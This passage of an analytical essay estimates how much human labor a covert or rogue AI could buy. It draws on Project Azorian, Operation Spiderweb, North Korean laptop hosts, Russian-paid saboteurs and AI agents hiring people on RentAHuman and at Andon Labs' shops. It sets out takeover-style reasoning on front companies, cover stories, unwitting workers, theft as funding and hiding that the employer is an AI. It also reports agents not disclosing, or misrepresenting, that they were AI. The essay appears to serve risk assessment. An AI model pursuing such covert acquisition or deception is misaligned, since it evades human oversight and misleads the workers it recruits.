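People would see a covert data center or chip fab, so its owner would have to lie about its purpose. The CIA told such a lie in the early 1970s to buy a project of comparable size, the Hughes Glomar Explorer. American yards built the 618-foot ship supposedly to mine the seabed, but the CIA wanted it to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, in an operation called Project Azorian. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, took far less labor, but Ukraine prepared part of it inside Russia.

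### Project Azorian

The Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific in March 1968 with three nuclear missiles aboard. The Soviet navy looked for it and gave up. The United States found the wreck about 1,560 miles northwest of Hawaii, more than three miles down, and in July 1969 the CIA set up a staff to recover it. According to the CIA's partly declassified internal history, published in *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010), senior officials at first gave the plan a 10% chance of success.

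The public knew the ship as the property of the industrialist Howard Hughes, whose Summa Corporation held the contracts. Global Marine, a California drilling firm, oversaw construction and ran the ship. Sun Shipbuilding in Pennsylvania built the hull, the aircraft maker Lockheed built the claw that would grip the submarine, and a San Diego yard built a covered barge to hide the claw. Hersh (1975) reported in the *New York Times* article *C.I.A. Ship Brought Up Part of Soviet Sub Lost in 1968* that the CIA awarded the contracts without competitive bidding.

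Sun laid the keel in November 1971, and the ship reached the wreck on July 4, 1974. The lift took eight days. Partway up, some of the claw's arms broke and most of the submarine fell back to the seabed. Only a 38-foot piece reached the surface, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

### Cost and labor

The CIA removed the cost overruns from the released history. *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (Bennett, 2024) cites a 1975 estimate of $350 million, or more than $2 billion in 2024 dollars. Aid and colleagues mention estimates of up to $500 million.

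The CIA's first request was much smaller. ADST (2016), an oral history archive of American diplomats, quotes a State Department official who remembered the CIA presenting a $28 million research program to the committee that approved covert operations. The committee then agreed to each further step. The official thought the committee would have asked more questions if it had seen the final price at the start. The $28 million may have covered only the early research, so it may not be comparable to the final price. Still, a buyer with even five times that amount could not have finished the project.

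The only total headcount comes from Time's 1975 article *The Great Submarine Snatch*, which put it at more than 4,000 people. If each spent one to three years on the project, they supplied 4,000 to 12,000 person-years. The project's cost provides a second estimate. At $200,000 to $500,000 per person-year in today's money, including materials and overheads, $2 billion would pay for 4,000 to 10,000 person-years. Both calculations rest on guesses, and the second includes some embodied labor, but they give the same order of magnitude.

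Azorian therefore took roughly 8 to 24 million person-hours. On-site work for a gigawatt data center takes about 10 million, and South Africa's bombs took perhaps 12 to 20 million. The Manhattan Project used 25 to 75 times as much labor as Azorian.

### How many people knew

Time reported that 40 of the ship's 170 crew members, the mining staff, knew about the submarine and that the others probably did not. If the same proportion held for the whole workforce, about three-quarters of the workers were unwitting.

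Hersh's article suggests a lower share of unwitting workers. He wrote that thousands of scientists and workmen had security clearance for the program. If that means 3,000 out of 4,000, and all of them knew the purpose, only a quarter were unwitting. However, a clearance doesn't prove that someone knew about the submarine, since the Manhattan Project also checked the backgrounds of many people without telling them about the bomb.

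Many of the crew may also not have believed the cover story. Robarge (2012), in *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print*, a review in the CIA's journal, attributes the good mood on board partly to the camaraderie of a secret and historic mission. That would be odd if most of the crew thought they were mining. Whatever they believed when they sailed, few can have stayed ignorant for long, because the recovered section contained the bodies of six Soviet sailors, whom the crew formally buried at sea, according to the CIA's *Project AZORIAN*.

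So a reasonable range for the unwitting share is a quarter to three-quarters. If unwitting workers stayed as long as the rest, they did 1,000 to 9,000 person-years of work, or at least two million hours, without knowing what it was for.

Some of these people were doing real mining business. Michigan Engineering (2020) describes John Hollett, an engineer whose job was to find customers for the mining technology. He did it conscientiously and approached the US Navy, which brought him too close to the secret. His boss reprimanded him, and the CIA decided to tell him the secret. First, its investigators claimed to work for Hughes and questioned his friends and neighbors about his drinking, drug use and marriage.

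### Why the cover story held

Hughes had a reputation for secrecy and for strange, expensive projects, so people expected something like a mysterious ship from him. His companies were private and did not have to explain their spending to shareholders or the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hersh's sources added that Hughes was known to be interested in ocean mining, and that the submarine happened to lie in an area rich in manganese nodules, the lumps of ore that a mining ship would collect.

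Some people doubted the story. The oceanographer Jacques Cousteau considered the mining plan implausible but took it seriously because Hughes didn't normally back unprofitable ventures. Time reported that some defense contractors doubted the ship's purpose after seeing the equipment specifications. People in Long Beach, the ship's home port in California, wondered why its seamen never came to the usual bars. None of them pursued their doubts, presumably because they had no reason to investigate.

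The Soviet Union did have a reason, and it had also received an anonymous note at its Washington embassy saying that the United States would try to salvage a Soviet submarine. Soviet naval commanders thought of K-129 but believed the water was far too deep for a salvage. Two Soviet ships later watched the Glomar Explorer for a total of about two weeks during the recovery. One came within 200 yards, and its crew apparently saw nothing to contradict the mining story.

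The difficulty of the task therefore protected the cover, and an AI with unexpected abilities might benefit in the same way. But this protection lasts only until people learn that the task is possible.

Ordinary labor disputes also threatened the mission. In 1973 the ship's engineers objected that mining technicians, not the captain, were really in charge, and the dispute went to court. That November a strike by a marine engineers' union interrupted the fitting out of the ship. The weather at the wreck allowed work for only about ten weeks a year, so a long strike could have delayed the mission until 1975, but the CIA could not explain this to the strikers.

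### How it broke

On June 5, 1974, burglars broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles. Summa believed they had taken a document linking Hughes to the CIA and the ship. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* describes how the agency asked the FBI for help, the FBI enlisted the Los Angeles police, and reporters were hearing rumors by autumn. Robarge notes that the document apparently never left the building. A security guard had found it and later destroyed it, so the search for it did more harm than the burglary.

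Other people had talked too. Hersh learned the project's supposed code name in 1973, and in September 1974 a crewman told a magazine editor about the mission, according to Time's *Show and Tell?*. With the embassy note, that makes at least three leaks from a workforce of about 4,000. That is too few to calculate a rate per worker, but enough to show that the workers' silence was not what kept the secret.

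The CIA's director, William Colby, asked journalists to hold the story. Hersh stopped his early research after such a request, and several newspapers and broadcasters agreed to wait. The *Los Angeles Times* published a garbled version in February 1975 that put the submarine in the wrong ocean. On March 18 the columnist Jack Anderson ignored Colby's appeal and described the project on national radio, and Hersh's full account appeared the next day.

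By then the secret had lasted more than five years, long enough for one recovery attempt but not a second. President Ford had approved another mission on February 6, the day before the first newspaper story appeared, and he canceled it in June. The Soviets had probably known for months. At a party near Washington in December 1974, a Soviet naval attaché warned an American officer that going back to the wreck would mean war.

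### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, small drones launched from trucks attacked military airfields deep inside Russia. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, had brought the drones and wooden cabins into Russia separately, and its helpers there hid the drones under the cabin roofs. Trucks then carried the cabins across the country. Videos and satellite images show burning and wrecked bombers, and Russia acknowledged attacks in five regions.

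Much of the rest relies on Ukraine's own claims. President Volodymyr Zelensky said preparations had taken a year, six months and nine days, and that the attack used 117 drones, each with its own operator. He also said the operation had an office in Russia next door to a branch of the FSB, the Russian security service, and that the people who had helped were safely out of the country before the attack. Ukraine had an interest in making the FSB look foolish, and no one outside the two governments can check most of these claims.

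Russian news outlets reported that several truck drivers said they had accepted ordinary jobs delivering cabins, and that someone had phoned them on the way to tell them where to stop. Drivers facing Russian investigators would have said this whether or not it was true. But their account is plausible, because the plan didn't require them to know anything, and telling them would have added risk.

Ukraine and Russia disagreed widely about the damage. The SBU claimed that it hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion in losses. American officials told Reuters that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Analysts who studied satellite images could confirm roughly a dozen damaged or destroyed. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that the aircraft were only damaged and that Russia would repair them, but the images show that several were destroyed. The American figures are probably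 the best. Satellite images can miss damage that leaves an aircraft in one piece.

Ukraine has not said how many people prepared the attack. If 50 to 200 people worked on it full time for 18 months, that would be 75 to 300 person-years. If the 117 operators also trained for three months each, that would add 29, for a total of about 100 to 330 person-years. Ten drivers working two 50-hour weeks each would account for 1,000 hours, at most half a percent of the total. Even if other unwitting people, such as carpenters and landlords, put in several times as many hours, all the unwitting work would be only a few percent of the total.

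| | Project Azorian | Operation Spiderweb |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 5 years | 18 months (Ukrainian statement) |
| People | more than 4,000 | about 170 to 320 (assumed) |
| Person-years | 4,000 to 12,000 | 100 to 330 |
| Person-hours | 8 to 24 million | 200,000 to 660,000 |
| Share by unwitting workers | 25% to 75% | a few percent at most |

The drivers mattered more than their small share of the labor suggests. Ukraine needed Russian drivers so that its vehicles would pass as normal traffic, and its staff in Kyiv could not have replaced them by working more hours. But such drivers were cheap to hire and easy to find.

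### What stood behind the buyers

The CIA could draw on the US Treasury, and it used intermediaries to hide where the money came from. When high costs nearly ended the project in August 1971, officials found more money. In 1972 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the navy and several others recommended stopping, but President Nixon overruled them. An AI spending stolen or secretly earned money could also overrule its doubters, but it could not draw on a national budget when costs rose.

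Hughes would also be hard to replace. His involvement explained the ship and the money. According to Hersh's sources, officials chose him partly for his patriotism, and he earned very little from the construction. An AI would have to recruit someone equally rich and discreet who was willing to lie for it, or build a company with enough history that a shipyard would not wonder where $2 billion had come from.

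Both governments also had trusted people on site. The CIA's mission director on the Glomar Explorer had crates stacked on the helicopter deck so that Soviet troops could not land there, and he picked a team to defend the control room while others destroyed secret material. Such decisions need someone who knows the mission's real purpose and will take risks for it. In Spiderweb, the drivers may have known nothing, but the people who loaded the drones must have known what they were loading. An AI could give a driver directions by phone, as the SBU's people reportedly did, but it would still need at least a few helpers who knew the purpose, or an arrangement in which no single job revealed it.

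These projects differ most clearly from an AI's in what happens after a leak. Colby could tell an editor that publication would harm the country, and most editors gave him time. After the exposure, American courts let the CIA refuse to confirm or deny that it had records of the project. If Zelensky's account is right, Ukraine could bring its agents home to a country that regarded them as heroes. An editor who learned of an AI's project would have every reason to publish. People who knowingly helped the AI would have no such country to return to, and would probably want far more money or a way to betray the AI first.

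The behavior of ordinary workers and suppliers does carry over. Sun Shipbuilding had a paying customer and a ship to build, and its welders did not need to be patriotic or to believe the manganese-mining cover story. A private firm with real money and a believable product could probably buy several thousand person-years of such work, since companies routinely do so for purposes they don't disclose. Hiding the purpose therefore removes much of the limit on headcount, but the buyer still needs money and at least a small number of people who know the truth. Azorian had 1,000 or more such people, by the estimates above.

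These cases probably make buying work under a false purpose look somewhat safer than it is, even allowing for cover stories that were never exposed. Azorian became famous partly because it stayed secret for so long, and Ukraine publicized Spiderweb because it had worked. Historians rarely write about front companies that banks or the police stopped in their first month.

### Neither result was decisive

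Azorian failed at its main task. By most accounts, the CIA recovered neither the missiles nor the code equipment, although a Russian panel concluded in 1993 that the agency had raised at least two nuclear torpedoes. Complete success would have given the United States valuable intelligence but no lasting control over the Soviet Union. Some American officers doubted even the value of the codes, because Soviet operators changed their machines' settings every day.

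Spiderweb did more than the Glomar Explorer with less labor. Most of the bombers Russia lost were types it no longer builds, so it can't easily replace them. If about 10 aircraft were destroyed, each took Ukraine some 10 to 33 person-years of work. But Russia had around a hundred other long-range bombers, and it continued its missile attacks on Ukraine in the following weeks. The loss mattered because Ukraine had an army in the field and allies supplying it, and even with both, the operation did not end the war.

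## Hiring strangers at a distance: human recruiters and AI agents

The CIA and Ukraine's SBU both had trusted staff close to the work. An AI would have to direct people it could never meet, and human organizers abroad already work under much the same limit. US court records and a tally of sabotage in Europe show how many people such organizers have used and what happened to them. Since early 2026, a few AI systems have also openly hired and managed people.

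### Hosts for North Korean remote workers

North Korea earns money by placing its IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. American employers think they have hired someone in the United States and send a laptop to an American address, so the scheme needs people at those addresses to keep the laptops.

Christina Chapman helped North Korean IT workers from her home in Arizona. The workers had obtained jobs at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Apostol (2025), in *US Resident Sentenced for Leading $17M North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme*, dates the scheme from October 2020 to October 2023, the month investigators searched her house and seized more than 90 laptops. The authorities arrested her in May 2024, according to Candid.Technology's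 *US citizen running North Korean IT worker scheme jailed for 8.5 years*. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850, which was the amount she had charged for her help, according to Fortune (2025).

Chapman's fee was about 1% of the scheme's revenue, or $59,000 a year. Working full time for all three years, she would have supplied 6,000 hours of labor. If the remote workers' jobs paid an average of $100,000 a year, the scheme's $17 million in revenue represents about 170 person-years of their work. But North Korea already controlled those workers, and had to find at most three person-years of labor in the United States.

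The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a second, larger group. Kejia Wang, of New Jersey, supervised at least five other hosts from about 2021 to October 2024, and together they kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. The scheme reached more than 100 companies and earned over $5 million, of which the six Americans received nearly $700,000. Six people working full time for that period would have supplied 23 person-years, or 46,000 hours. But their pay averaged only about $31,000 a year each, so many probably worked part time.

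Wang was hired partly in person. He traveled to China twice in 2023 to meet people behind the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. An AI would have no such prior relationship to draw on.

Chapman hosted computers for three years before her home was searched, and Wang's group operated for just under four. Both periods come from cases that ended in court, so they are a poor guide to how long hosts last on average. Some hosts may have quit after a month, and others may never have been noticed. North Korea has sent out thousands of IT workers, and these seven Americans were almost certainly not the only people helping them.

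The hosts received most of the punishment. Wang was sentenced to 108 months in prison and another host, Zhenxing Wang, to 92, while eight other people indicted in the case were still at large in April 2026. An AI might be just as hard to arrest. But the searches stopped the work at those addresses, and an employer that escapes arrest still has to replace the people and equipment it lost.

### Paid saboteurs in Europe

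Organizers acting for Russia have paid people across Europe to commit arson, vandalism and other sabotage, often recruiting them through messaging apps. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC count the incidents they can attribute to Russia. *Russia’s Crime Terror Nexus*, a news summary of their 2025 report, reports 110 incidents involving 131 people. The authorities foiled 21 of the incidents (19%), and the other 89 went ahead.

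By February 2026 the count had risen to 151 incidents and 172 people, according to ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026). Only 12 of the 41 additional incidents took place after the summer of 2025. The researchers found the other 29 by reviewing earlier events, so much of the increase comes from better information. The campaign had grown earlier, however, with arson and serious sabotage linked to Russia rising from 12 acts in 2023 to 34 in 2024, according to Fosse 107, a British radio station.

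About 95% of the 172 people had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and nearly all of them acted at least partly for money. Around half traveled to the target country for the job, most of them for a few hundred euros. Committed supporters of Russia often received several thousand, probably because they were willing to attempt more ambitious attacks.

Some of the attacks that went ahead still failed. In September 2024, one network sent two teams in turn to burn the equipment of a Lithuanian manufacturer that supplies Ukraine, and the second team could not set it alight. In November 2025, three people blew up railway tracks in eastern Poland, but no train derailed.

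Arrests are common but far from certain. Serbia arrested 11 people in September 2025 over a series of provocations in France and Germany, but a twelfth, who had reportedly trained them, remained free. The three who attacked the Polish railway returned to Belarus. Many participants also seem to remain unidentified. About 90% of the known perpetrators worked with at least one other person. If each of the 151 incidents involved two people and nobody took part twice, there would have been about 300 participants, and the known perpetrators would be little more than half of them.

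The number of hours each person worked is a guess. If each of the 172 people worked 40 to 200 hours, including travel and preparation, the total is 6,900 to 34,400 hours, or 3 to 17 person-years over four years. The true figure could be several times higher, since German authorities alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the perpetrators. Even ten times as much labor would be 34 to 172 person-years, roughly the range estimated above for Operation Spiderweb alone.

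Sabotage is unusually easy to commission this way because each job is short, can succeed without the others, and doesn't have to be done well. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, points out in The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks spread fear and take up security services' time. A half-built factory brings its owner no comparable benefit, and building one requires workers to return every day for months and do their jobs in the right order. Russia's recruitment of 172 people for separate jobs is therefore weak evidence that it could have hired 172 strangers to build something together.

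Many of the recruits weren't complete strangers. ICCT found that friends were crucial in recruiting young people, and that some Ukrainian refugees heard from acquaintances who had stayed in occupied territory and now worked for Russian military intelligence. Russia could draw on these connections because it has a large diaspora, an occupying army and intelligence officers with contacts built up over years.

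### RentAHuman

In February 2026, two software entrepreneurs opened RentAHuman, a website where AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) can hire people. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes it as similar to other sites for odd jobs, except that the customer is software with its own digital wallet. Typical jobs include collecting parcels, taking photographs and attending meetings.

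Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, analyzed all 303 job listings that were publicly visible on February 20. A single listing can have hundreds of places, for example for people to follow a social media account, and the listings offered 12,049 places in total. Median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. Over 90% allowed remote work.

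The site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the site claimed more than 776,000 in July. But registering takes little effort, and very few of these people found work.

Mehta and Deshkumar's text is inconsistent about how few. It puts the number of listings with at least some places filled at 295 out of 303. But their table of listings by status has 168 still open and 50 canceled, which leaves only 85 that someone had assigned, completed or partly filled. Their next sentence divides the same 295 "fills" among listings and puts 194 of them in just nine. The 295 must therefore be places:

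295 / 12,049 ≈ 2.4%

Another table in the study gives a rate of 0.8%, or about 96 places, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Even at the higher figure, the site had one filled place for every 1,800 registered workers.

A place could also go unfilled even though someone had done the work. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent proof, and was neither accepted nor paid. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing. The study reports about 51,000 applications in one passage and 30,000 in another. If one in ten applications included ten minutes of useful work, applicants did 500 to 850 hours of it. If each filled place took two hours, those places add another 190 to 590 hours. The total would be roughly 700 to 1,400 hours, less than one person-year.

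It is unclear how much of this work an AI commissioned. Only 99 of the 303 listings came through programmatic channels, which let software post a job without using the website. Of these, 52 came through ordinary software keys and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other programs. Even these 99 may not have come from an AI acting by itself, because a person can write a program that posts jobs or tell an AI exactly what to post.

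Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, too fast to type each one by hand. Another system had workers telephone a public library to confirm its opening hours, then fed their answers back to a computer. These patterns are good evidence of automation, but a simple script could produce them as well as an AI could. One listing offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and included the words "I need a body." An AI may have written that, or a person may have meant it as a joke. The count could also miss some AI activity, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like a human user.

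Listings from programmatic channels filled 0.3% to 0.4% of their places, compared with 1.1% for those from the website. Together with the overall rate of 0.8%, these rates imply that programmatic listings offered about 4,800 places and filled about 17. If the correct overall total of filled places is 295, programmatic listings might have filled 50. At two hours per filled place, software bought somewhere between 34 and 100 hours of labor, and autonomous AI systems bought an unknown part of that.

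Applicants could not have known which listings were programmatic, because the site labeled 300 of the 303 as coming from humans, including all 99 programmatic ones. An AI could therefore hide what it was from its workers without effort. Hiding this from the site's owners would be harder, since they can see which account posted each job and read what it asks for. Seven simple screening rules tested on the listings flagged 52 of them, only one of which was harmless. RentAHuman apparently had no such screening at the time, but a site that attracted police attention could introduce it quickly.

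### AI systems with human staff

Running a business with regular employees is closer to what a large project would need. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems in real businesses, signed a three-year shop lease at $7,500 a month and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. It gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The shop opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles and gifts. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not Anthropic's most capable model.

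Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. It also chose the stock, set the prices and commissioned a mural. People at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). After four months the agent was directing three employees. Two or three people working full time for 17 weeks would have supplied 1,400 to 2,000 hours. The shop had therefore probably received more AI-directed labor than all the programmatic listings on RentAHuman did in that site's first two weeks.

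The shop lost money. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, while Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes it as "down $62,000." One outlet may have confused the remaining balance with the loss. Andon Labs had not expected a profit, and a new shop run by a person could easily have lost as much.

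Luna's management errors are more revealing. During the opening weekend it lost track of the staff schedule and had to find someone at the last minute. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for a storefront in San Francisco. It excused all 27 late arrivals and approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* recounts that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but did not apply it until Andon Labs told it to search its records. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

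Accounts differ on how independent Luna is. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the AI's voice on Andon Market's website, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults its human "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The Next Web says that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt. That seems too strong, because Luna chose its first employees after only a general instruction to open a shop. But the staff clearly make up for shortcomings that the post doesn't mention. One of them, Kaia Rivera, told the *New York Times* that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things.

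Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on April 18, 2026, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026). Its manager is another agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona hired two baristas and directs them through Slack, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports. It also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, an error Andon Labs described in a post quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). By May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Two full-time baristas would have worked about 240 hours in the café's first three weeks.

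| Case | People | Period | Person-hours, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 1 | 3 years | up to 6,000 |
| Wang and other hosts | 6 | just under 4 years | up to 46,000 |
| Sabotage for Russia | 172 identified | 4 years | 6,900 to 34,400 |
| RentAHuman, all listings | 96 to 295 filled places | 2 weeks | 700 to 1,400 |
| RentAHuman, programmatic listings | about 17 to 50 filled places | 2 weeks | 34 to 100 |
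| Andon Labs' shop | 2 to 3 | 4 months | 1,400 to 2,000 |
| Andon Labs' café | 2 | 3 weeks | 240 |

The human organizers in these cases got at most a few tens of person-years of work, spread over three or four years. The AI systems got at most about one person-year, with the knowledge and help of the company that ran them. The comparison is a little unfair to AI systems, which have only just started hiring people. Three workers employed for the full three years of the shop's lease would supply nine person-years. The experiment also wasn't meant to test how many people an AI could manage.

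### From three workers to thousands

More capable systems would probably make fewer of Luna's mistakes. Better memory and tools can fix errors like losing a schedule or misreading a location menu. Andon Labs saw some improvement of this kind in Project Vend, in which an agent ran a small shop at Anthropic's offices. The first version lost money and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. After an upgrade to the model and its tools, revenue improved and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and imposters, which would be a serious weakness in an employer that can't meet anyone in person.

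Software is also easy to copy, so if one agent can manage three people, a thousand copies could in principle manage 3,000 without anyone having to train a thousand supervisors. Ride-hailing companies already use software to assign jobs to far more drivers than that. But their drivers work separately, and the companies still have human staff to deal with regulators and disputes.

On a construction site, one manager's mistake delays other crews. Suppose 100 agents each run a crew, and each agent independently makes a scheduling error on 1% of days that leaves its crew short. The chance that at least one crew is short on a given day is

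1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A thousand shops could tolerate that error rate, because a closed shop does not stop the others from trading. A building project would need much more reliable agents, or enough spare workers to cover for the mistakes.

Other obstacles have less to do with the agent's ability. Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's staff and guarantees their pay. A covert AI would need a front company to act as the legal employer, with at least one person willing to sign for it. Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, has said that the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Andon Labs also chose the premises, supplied the money and can end the experiment at any time, although Fortune (2026) quotes Petersson describing his businesses as having no human "decision-makers."

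Hiding that the boss is an AI may be easy at first. Luna offered some applicants a job after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, and it did not always disclose that it was an AI unless they asked. Hiding this from an employee for months would be harder. Rivera knew she worked for an AI and treated its lapses as a nuisance, but a worker who had not been told might start to wonder why the manager never visited and kept losing track of the rules.

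## How much labor an AI could covertly buy

AI systems have hired too few people so far to show how much labor a richer and more capable one could buy. We can start an estimate with money, the easiest limit to calculate, and then consider what the money can't buy.

### From money to hours

The amount of labor a budget buys is

person-hours = money × share spent on labor / full hourly cost

The full hourly cost is everything an employer pays for an hour of work, including insurance, paid leave and payroll taxes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), it averaged $51.23 in the American construction industry in March 2026, of which $35.54 was wages. For private-industry workers at the 10th wage percentile, it was $18.06. The table below uses $51.23 as the skilled rate and $18.06 as the low-wage rate.

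The construction average includes laborers and office staff, so a crew of specialists would probably cost more. Union members in construction, mining and manufacturing cost $68.09 an hour, a third above the skilled rate. The figures are still current, since the average for all private industry rose only from $46.60 in March to $46.89 in June, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026).

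A project also needs materials, tools and premises. If half the money goes to labor, which is only an assumption, the formula gives:

| Budget | Low-wage work at $18.06 an hour | Skilled construction work at $51.23 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 28,000 hours (14 person-years) | 9,800 hours (5 person-years) |
| $100 million | 2.8 million hours (1,400 person-years) | 980,000 hours (490 person-years) |
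| $10 billion | 277 million hours (138,000 person-years) | 98 million hours (49,000 person-years) |

Spending the entire budget on labor would only double these figures, but needing expensive equipment could cut them by much more than half. On-site work accounts for about 1% of the cost of a gigawatt data center, and at that share $10 billion buys about 980 person-years of skilled work.

The hourly cost could also be too high or too low. A buyer who paid construction workers their wages and nothing else would save 31%, but unpaid taxes and uninsured injuries give the authorities a reason to investigate. Wages are lower in many other countries. But people who know a job is illegal usually want more money for it. If they charge three times the normal rate, the same budget buys a third of the hours, a loss of 0.5 orders of magnitude.

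The United States has enough construction workers for any budget in the table. Construction employment was 8.3 million in June 2026, according to AGC (2026), a trade association of American building contractors. Hiring 49,000 workers for a year would take 0.6% of that total. But construction pay rose 4.8% over the year, compared with 3.4% in the private sector as a whole, so a buyer would have to compete for workers.

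### Which budgets are plausible

AI agents earned very little from honest freelance work when researchers first measured it. The Remote Labor Index, published by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, tested agents on 240 freelance projects that people had completed for a total of about $144,000. The best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of them, worth about $1,700. Models have improved a lot since then, so an agent would probably earn more now.

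An agent that completed every project would have earned only $144,000. It would have to do seven times as much work to reach $1 million, and it would have to pay for its own computing. Earning that much seems possible for a capable AI with many copies, since each copy can look for separate customers. An AI could also run a business, but the AI-managed shop in San Francisco was still losing money after four months.

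An analysis by METR (2024) covers larger sums. It considers "rogue" AI agents, which copy themselves and which no person or organization controls. METR first thought that such agents might struggle to earn enough to buy more hardware, but it concluded that even fairly weak agents had many possible sources of income. It saw no decisive barrier to their growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people. No AI has done this, so the conclusion is a judgment about what could happen.

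The median American private-sector worker earns $24.15 an hour. If an AI could do the work of 1,000 people at that wage, each working 2,000 hours a year, it would earn roughly $48 million a year and reach $100 million in just over two years, before the cost of computing. But customers would have to buy two million hours of work from it each year. If other AI systems offered the same work, the price would probably fall well below a human wage.

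Theft can bring in more. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis attributes $2.02 billion of cryptocurrency theft in 2025 to North Korea, up from $1.34 billion in 2024. A single theft from the exchange Bybit accounted for about $1.5 billion of the 2025 total, so the amount could easily be much lower in another year. If North Korea could spend half of the 2025 total on labor, it could buy 9,900 person-years at the skilled rate or 28,000 at the low-wage rate.

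An AI might keep much less than it stole. Investigators recover or freeze some stolen funds, and helpers take a share. North Korea's thieves live in a country that won't arrest them, a protection an AI wouldn't have. A large theft would also start a search for the thief just when the AI needed to hire people unnoticed.

North Korea would need five years to steal $10 billion at its 2025 rate, and Chainalysis attributes only $6.75 billion in total thefts to the country through the end of 2025. Earning $10 billion honestly in one year would require the work of about 207,000 people at the median wage. A business of that size has auditors, tax inspectors and large customers, so it could not hide its existence. An AI could have $10 billion to spend if it already directed a large company's money, but a hidden AI starting from nothing is unlikely to raise that much. A covert buyer could plausibly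 raise $1 million and possibly $100 million, but $1 billion would require a success on the scale of North Korea's best year.

### Finding and checking people

Suppose an AI spends $100 million on 490 person-years of skilled work over two years. It would employ an average of 245 people, and about 370 at the peak if the ratio of peak to average is about 1.5, as in the invented factory. With the usual turnover in construction, around 600 people would work on the project at some point, and with Hanford's wartime turnover, more than 1,500 would.

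An AI could interview all the applicants quickly, because copies can hold many conversations at once, but it would still lack information about them. The Manhattan District could ask the FBI to check its applicants, whereas a private employer has to rely on references, licenses and commercial background checks. These can reveal a criminal record or a false qualification, but they are much less likely to reveal that someone will go to the police. Some skills, such as welding, also need testing in person because someone has to inspect the work.

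Recruiting people who have to know the project's purpose is a larger difficulty because, unlike someone who turns down an ordinary building job, someone who turns down an illegal one has learned something important. If one candidate in ten accepts, recruiting 20 knowing helpers leaves 180 others who have heard the offer and have no reason to protect the buyer. The buyer could offer more money, but unusually high pay for simple work is itself suspicious.

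An AI would therefore have reason to hire existing firms instead of recruiting individuals. A construction company already has crews, foremen and a payroll, so the AI might need to hire ten contractors rather than 600 workers. The contractors would do most of the worker vetting. They would also want to check their customer, including its credit and permits, and a front company would have to satisfy them before work began.

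### Directing work from a distance

An AI can direct much physical work remotely using drawings, cameras and phone calls, but some mistakes are hard to see on camera, such as a badly joined pipe behind a finished wall. If the project needs one reliable supervisor for every 20 workers, a workforce of 245 needs about 12.

A contractor's foremen can fill this role without knowing the purpose, if the design makes sense to them. They know what a warehouse or a cooling plant normally looks like. Good foremen will ask about anything unusual in the design, and an AI that tells them to build it anyway loses the benefit of their judgment. The AI could invent a reason, but it would have to fit everything else the foremen can see.

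Poor supervision wastes hours, but the waste has to be very large to matter when labor is compared in orders of magnitude. If a third of the paid hours are wasted, the 490 person-years become about 330, a loss of 0.18 orders of magnitude. If half are wasted, the loss is 0.3 orders of magnitude. More seriously, some essential part might never work because nobody on site understands what is wrong with it.

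### How long secrets last

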